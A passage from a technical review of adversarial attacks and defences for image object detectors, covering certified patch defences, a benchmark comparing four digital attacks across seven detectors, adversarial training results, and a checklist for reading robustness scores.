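| COCO | DetectorGuard | no | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | no | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | yes | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

They set the confidence thresholds so that the defended detector finds 80% of the objects in clean VOC images and 60% in clean COCO images. Against a distant patch, the certificate with labels therefore covers about 70% as many objects as the detector would normally find. AP50 on clean images fell only from 94.3 to 92.9 on VOC and from 70.3 to 69.3 on COCO.

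The last column matters most for the physical trials, where the stickers and printed patches were on the stop sign or the person. It also gives the rate against an attacker who can put the patch anywhere, because patches on the object are the hardest to defend against.

These rates use $T = 0$, so a box with the right label counts even if it touches only a corner of the dog or covers the whole image. A stricter version for distant patches requires an IoU above 0.5 and certifies about 50% of objects on VOC and 40% on COCO. Neither version rules out phantom objects.

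ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 images a second on VOC with eight graphics cards and other optimisations, but DetectorGuard gives better guarantees when the defender can use less than about 20 times the normal computation.

Two patches are even harder to defend against. On 200 VOC images with two patches of 0.5% each, certified recall was 51.7% for distant patches and 5.1% for patches on the object. Xiang and colleagues checked only one in every 2,500 possible pairs of patch positions, so these figures are estimates rather than complete proofs.

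### Progress since 2022

Much of the later work applies the same ideas to other tasks. *COMMIT* (2024) applies median smoothing to the three-dimensional boxes that a car computes from several sensors, and derives a lower bound on their IoU under certain transformations of the scene. *FS-IQA* (2025) uses median smoothing in software that rates image quality, and adds the noise to the network's features instead of the pixels.

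*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by replacing most of the repeated runs with a calculation on class probabilities. For image classifiers, this cuts the computation needed for a certificate by nearly a factor of ten, and by up to 494 times on small devices. A similar reduction would bring 2,000 detector runs down to about 200, but the method might not carry over to detectors because box coordinates aren't probabilities.

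*CertMask* (2025) builds a set of masks that provably covers every patch position and reports better certified accuracy than earlier defences. It leaves patches of unknown size to future work, whereas ObjectSeeker already handles them. In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues still considered median smoothing an attractive approach for detectors, but too slow when detections are needed quickly.

### Proofs and attack tests

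For small changes spread over the whole image, adversarial training has produced much higher scores than certification. On COCO, the Faster R-CNN with a robust ConvNeXt-T backbone had an AP50 of 32.4 under attack, while the smoothed YOLOv3 had a certified score of 4.2 for changes many times smaller. A stronger attack could lower the Faster R-CNN's score, but the YOLOv3 score is guaranteed against every attack within the certified radius, apart from a tiny chance of sampling error.

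Patch certificates are closer to being useful, at least when the patch is away from the object. They don't help much against adversarial clothing, which covers most of the wearer, because any mask that removes the clothing also removes the person. The evidence for defences such as PBCAT therefore still comes from testing them against attacks.

A certified rate on VOC or COCO is also of little use for judging an individual object in a new photograph. ObjectSeeker needs an object's true bounding box to certify it, and that box is available in a labelled test set but not in a car on the road. The car can still run the defence, but nobody can tell which pedestrians in view the defence is certain to detect.

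## Why results from different papers are hard to compare

A score measured under attack depends on the test images, the detector, the attack's settings and the definition of success, and these four rarely all match between papers. In February 2026, Winter and colleagues published a survey of about 40 attacks on detectors, together with a benchmark that runs four of them under the same conditions. Certified scores, by contrast, come with an exact description of the attacks they cover.

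### Different images, measures and budgets

The four attacks in the benchmark are OSFD, EBAD, CAA and PhantomSponges. Their original papers tested them in these ways:

| Attack | Test images | Main measure | What epsilon limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSFD | 2,000 images from VOC 2012 | mAP | roughly the largest pixel change |
| EBAD | VOC 2007 and COCO | success rate | the largest pixel change |
| CAA | VOC 2007 and COCO | success rate | the change in each iteration |
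| PhantomSponges | street scenes, traffic signs and VOC | objects created, running time, recall | the L2 length of the perturbation |

The same epsilon can therefore allow very different changes to an image. In Winter and colleagues' tests with epsilon set to 10, EBAD changed pixel values by at most 10 levels, while the largest change in each CAA image averaged 44 levels. OSFD, with epsilon set to 5, changed pixel values by up to 7 levels.

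Success rates are also hard to compare because papers define success differently. EBAD succeeds if the chosen object gets the attacker's label on a box with an IoU above 0.3. For ASC, an attack that makes objects vanish, a detection counts as correct if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence is above a threshold that differs between detectors. An attack that moves a dog's box until its IoU is 0.4 but leaves the label unchanged would therefore count as a failure under EBAD's rule but as making the dog vanish under ASC's.

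### Four attacks on seven detectors

Winter and colleagues took seven detectors already trained on COCO and tested them on the VOC 2007 test set, whose classes all have a counterpart in COCO. They chose recent digital attacks with public code and left out patches, because the size of a patch and the size of a whole-image perturbation have no common scale. They found no recent vanishing attack with public code, so the benchmark doesn't cover that kind of attack.

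OSFD distorts the features that matter most for recognising objects and amplifies the surrounding features. It isn't designed to cause a particular kind of error.

*Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) describes EBAD, an attack that tries to change an object's label. EBAD computes the perturbation on several detectors at once and adjusts each one's weight to suit the detector under attack (the victim). The attacker repeatedly submits an image to the victim, reads the victim's loss and refines the perturbation. In the benchmark, the victim was always one of the detectors used to compute the perturbation.

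CAA also changes labels, but uses information about which objects usually appear together and where. PhantomSponges adds the same perturbation to every image to create phantom objects that overload NMS, ideally without hiding the real ones.

### Separating wrong labels from wrong boxes

Besides mAP, the benchmark reports two scores meant to separate localization errors from classification errors. AP_loc is average precision computed from box positions, ignoring labels. The classification success ratio (CSR) measures how often objects get the right label. All three scores use an IoU threshold of 0.5.

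Suppose a test set contains four dogs and four cats, and a detector finds all eight with the right labels and no false boxes. Its mAP, AP_loc and CSR are all 100. An attack then relabels two dogs as cats without moving their boxes. AP_loc stays at 100, and CSR falls to 75 because six of the eight labels are still right. The AP for dogs falls to 50. If the two false cats have lower confidence scores than the real ones, the AP for cats is still 100, so mAP is 75.

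If the attack had instead moved the boxes of two dogs too far to count as correct, and these boxes also ranked last, mAP would again be 75. But AP_loc would also fall to 75, showing that the boxes had moved.

The real attacks mostly followed the expected pattern. On YOLOv3, the version of EBAD aimed at that detector lowered CSR by 51.0% and AP_loc by only 19.5%. OSFD disrupted both tasks, lowering CSR by 70.2% and AP_loc by 93.5%. PhantomSponges had little effect on either, lowering CSR by 11.4% and AP_loc by 10.1%. The published AP_loc and CSR figures for FCOS are identical to those for Mask R-CNN throughout, although their mAP scores differ. At least one of the two rows must contain a copying error, so neither is safe to use.

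### How visible the changes are

To compare the attacks' cost, Winter and colleagues measured how much each one changed the images. LPIPS, their preferred measure, runs the original and the attacked image through a classification network and computes the distance between the two sets of features. Earlier research had found that distances of this kind match human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. The averages on VOC 2007 were:

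| Attack | Largest pixel change | L2 length | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, epsilon 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
| CAA, epsilon 10 | 44 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
| OSFD, from Faster R-CNN | 7 | 7,708 | 0.17 |
| OSFD, from YOLOv3 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.20 |
| PhantomSponges | 90 | 9,746 | 0.23 |
| CAA, epsilon 30 | 56 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, epsilon 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.40 |
| EBAD, epsilon 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.62 |

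The researchers could hardly notice perturbations with an average LPIPS below 0.2, but they saw marks when it was above 0.3. They didn't test this on other viewers, and LPIPS varied a lot between images under the same attack.

The maximum pixel change is a poor guide to how visible an attack is. CAA with an epsilon of 10 changes some values by four times as much as EBAD does at the same setting, yet the two have nearly the same LPIPS. Winter and colleagues also note that OSFD has the smallest maximum change in the table but a higher LPIPS than both.

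The OSFD example is less convincing than it looks, because some of the L2 distance must come from resizing the images. VOC photographs are at most 500 pixels on each side, so they contain at most 750,000 colour values. Changing all of them by 7 levels gives an L2 distance of 7 × √750,000, or about 6,060, which is less than either average for OSFD. OSFD works on resized images. Winter and colleagues measured the largest change at that size, but resized the images back to their original dimensions before measuring L2 and LPIPS. The resizing may also have made the LPIPS too high.

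### Attacks that fail outside their own setting

Winter and colleagues considered two more attacks and rejected both. The first was TOG, whose untargeted version reduced the YOLOv3 supplied with TOG's code from 78.72 mAP to 1.88. On the YOLOv3 from MMDetection, a widely used software library, the same attack reduced the score only from 75.84 to 59.47. Under the vanishing, fabrication and relabelling versions, the MMDetection model still scored at least 66.87.

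The two YOLOv3 detectors are separate implementations with different clean scores, so this is a transfer attack and doesn't show that MMDetection's YOLOv3 is robust. Chow and colleagues found that TOG's perturbations withstand resizing better than those of some other attacks, but this is evidently not enough to make them transfer from one YOLOv3 to another.

The test also failed to reproduce some of TOG's original results. On the YOLOv3 model that came with the code, TOG's vanishing attack reduced mAP to 17.22 and its fabrication attack reduced it to 37.09, while the original paper reported less than 4 for both. Different model weights, attack settings or scoring software could each explain the gap.

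The second attack, AFOG (2025), computes perturbations directly on transformer-based detectors. DETR's mAP was 80.3 on clean images. With a maximum change of 30 levels, AFOG cut it to 13.23 when DETR received the attacked images at the size AFOG had produced, but only to 66.56 when the images were first returned to their original size. An attacker who can deliver an image at exactly the right size would still succeed, and one who can't might do better by including the resizing in the gradient computation. A paper that reports either score needs to state what happened to the image between the attack and the detector.

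### Transfer to newer detectors

The next table gives the percentage of its clean mAP that each detector lost. OSFD appears three times, for perturbations computed on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. CAA was computed on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together, and EBAD was aimed at YOLOv3, both with an epsilon of 30:

| Detector and backbone | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD, YOLOv3 | OSFD, Faster R-CNN | OSFD, Mask R-CNN | Phantom-Sponges |
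|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, DarkNet-53 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 | 10.9 |
| YOLOX, CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
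| DINO, Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

The transformer-based detector DINO (not the DINOv3 backbone) lost less mAP than any other detector under every attack, and Winter and colleagues conclude that all the attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer-based designs like it. Their text gives DINO's largest loss under OSFD as 27.3%, but their table also lists OSFD computed on Mask R-CNN, which cut DINO's mAP by 40.2%, from 89.6 to about 54. The other detectors lost much more, but DINO's loss is still too large to call the attack a failure.

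This Mask R-CNN has a smaller version of DINO's Swin transformer backbone. Perturbations made with it had a greater effect on DINO, which agrees with earlier evidence that perturbations often transfer better between detectors with related backbones.

Transformers were not consistently more robust than older convolutional networks. Mask R-CNN, which has a transformer backbone, lost 77.6% or more to OSFD attacks computed on convolutional detectors. DETR, which has a transformer behind a ResNet-50, lost about 90%. Under CAA and EBAD, the convolutional YOLOX lost less than Mask R-CNN did. DINO differs from the others in size, training and design, so the benchmark can't show which of these protects it. Nobody in this study attacked DINO directly, so its white-box robustness is also unknown.

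Transfer results also depend on the attack's settings. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) found that transfer peaked at about 20 iterations, after which the perturbation began to overfit to the detector used to create it. Running an attack for longer can therefore make it less effective against other detectors even as it becomes more effective against the original one.

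### Training on mixed attacks

Winter and colleagues also used the attacks for adversarial training. They took the COCO-trained detectors and trained them further on VOC 2007 images, either clean or attacked. These are some of the mAP scores for YOLOv3, with OSFD perturbations computed on the original YOLOv3:

| Further training on | Clean | CAA, 30 | EBAD, 10 | EBAD, 50 | OSFD | Phantom-Sponges |
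|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA, 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 72.1 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD, 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 67.6 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD, 50 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

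Training on a mixture of OSFD and EBAD gave the best overall result. YOLOv3 kept a clean mAP of 73.0 and scored between 64.8 and 73.7 under all the attacks tested. Compared with training on OSFD alone, the mixture added 11.3 points under the strongest EBAD attack, but that attack was in the training mixture. It added 4.5 and 2.0 points under CAA and PhantomSponges, the two attacks not used in training. Faster R-CNN, trained on the same mixture, scored 74.3 on clean images and 62.1 to 73.1 under attack.

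Winter and colleagues also tried replacing some of the attacked images with clean ones. When a quarter of the training images carried CAA perturbations, YOLOv3 gained 2.0 points on clean images but fell from 53.0 to 23.0 under OSFD. They recommend training on attacked images only.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. YOLOv3 scored 73.5 on clean images after training on OSFD images alone, but 71.8 when half of the training images were clean. More clean images should raise the clean score, so the result could easily vary by one or two points between training runs, which is more than the gap between several of the mixtures.

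### Were the attacks recomputed?

The robust scores of 64.8 to 73.7 look much higher than any in the earlier re-tests. With Li and colleagues' best training method, a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 69.7 on clean VOC 2007 images and 32.2 under the classification attack. Winter and colleagues' Faster R-CNN, which has the same type of backbone, had a lowest score of 62.1 under attack. Both teams report AP at an IoU of 0.5.

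Li and colleagues computed their attack on the defended detector, but Winter and colleagues do not say that they recomputed theirs for each defended detector. Two patterns in their results suggest that they reused images made for the original detectors.

Several detectors scored higher under attack than without it. The YOLOv3 trained on the mixture scored 73.7 under the weaker CAA attack and 73.0 on clean images, and the one trained on the strongest EBAD images scored 70.0 under the weakest EBAD attack and 68.7 on clean images. An attack computed against the detector being tested should rarely raise its score.

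Further training on clean images raised YOLOv3's score under the weakest EBAD attack from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute the increase to a smaller difference between training and test images. However, a perturbation fitted to the old parameters can lose much of its effect when the parameters change. Ordinary training gives little protection against white-box attacks, so a new attack fitted to the retrained model would probably have worked about as well as before.

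For example, suppose a detector with two inputs computes its score for "dog" as $2x_1 - x_2$, and an attacker may change each input by up to 8. The worst change lowers $x_1$ by 8 and raises $x_2$ by 8, which lowers the score by 24. Further training then changes the formula to $x_1 + 2x_2$. The old perturbation now raises the score by 8, but an attacker who recomputes it lowers both inputs by 8, and the score again falls by 24. The detector is as vulnerable as before, which can't be seen by testing it only on the old perturbed images.

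The robust classifier of Mądry and colleagues likewise did far better on attack images computed against an undefended copy than on those computed against the classifier itself. If Winter and colleagues reused attack images computed against another model, their scores measure resistance to transfer attacks, while those of Li and colleagues measure resistance to white-box attacks. The training may still have made the detectors more robust, but finding out how much would require running the same white-box attack on both teams' detectors.

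Computing time is one possible reason for reusing attacked images. OSFD took 44 seconds per image, so attacking all 4,952 VOC test images once takes about 60 hours on one graphics card, and CAA takes nearly twice as long. Making new images for every model multiplies that time, and Winter and colleagues trained two dozen versions of YOLOv3 alone. Fixed images are also useful for measuring how well a defence works against an attacker who has only the public, undefended model.

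Other shared benchmarks must solve the same problem. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tests 11 patch defences on 11 detectors and provides 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. It found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, so a good score on the ready-made images does not show that a defence will withstand such attacks. DetecBench, from *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), runs FGSM, PGD and image corruptions on COCO, VOC 2007 and LVIS. Users choose the attack parameters, so two DetecBench scores are comparable only if those parameters match.

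### A checklist for reading a robustness score

Before comparing two robustness scores on VOC or COCO, a reader can check the following:

- Which model did the attacker compute the perturbation on? Unless it was the defended detector itself, with the defence included in the gradients, the score is for a transfer attack and probably overstates white-box robustness.
- How thorough was the attack? The number of steps and the step size should both be in the paper, since a badly chosen step size alone can make a defence look strong.
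- What does epsilon limit? It may be the final change, the change per step or the L2 length, and the pixel scale may run to 1 or to 255.
- Which errors did the attack try to cause? A defence tested only against relabelling may fail against attacks on box positions or objectness. Attacks that the defence did not train on are more informative than those it did.
- What happened to the image after the attack? Resizing or cropping can destroy a perturbation that would otherwise have worked.
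- Which score is it? AP50, COCO AP and the old eleven-point VOC score are not interchangeable, and neither are percentages and points. DINO's loss of 40.2% is a loss of 36 points.
- What is the clean score of the same detector? YOLOX lost 10.6% under CAA and still scored about 78, nearly as much as FCOS without any attack.
- Which images did the researchers use for training and testing? A subset of 2,000 images, or a detector trained on COCO and tested on VOC, can give a different result from the usual VOC protocol.
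- Did the researchers run the competing defences themselves? Scores copied from older papers come from other attacks and other baselines, and some have not survived a re-test.
- Is the difference larger than the variation between training runs? If the paper reports only one run for each method, a lead of one or two points is weak evidence.
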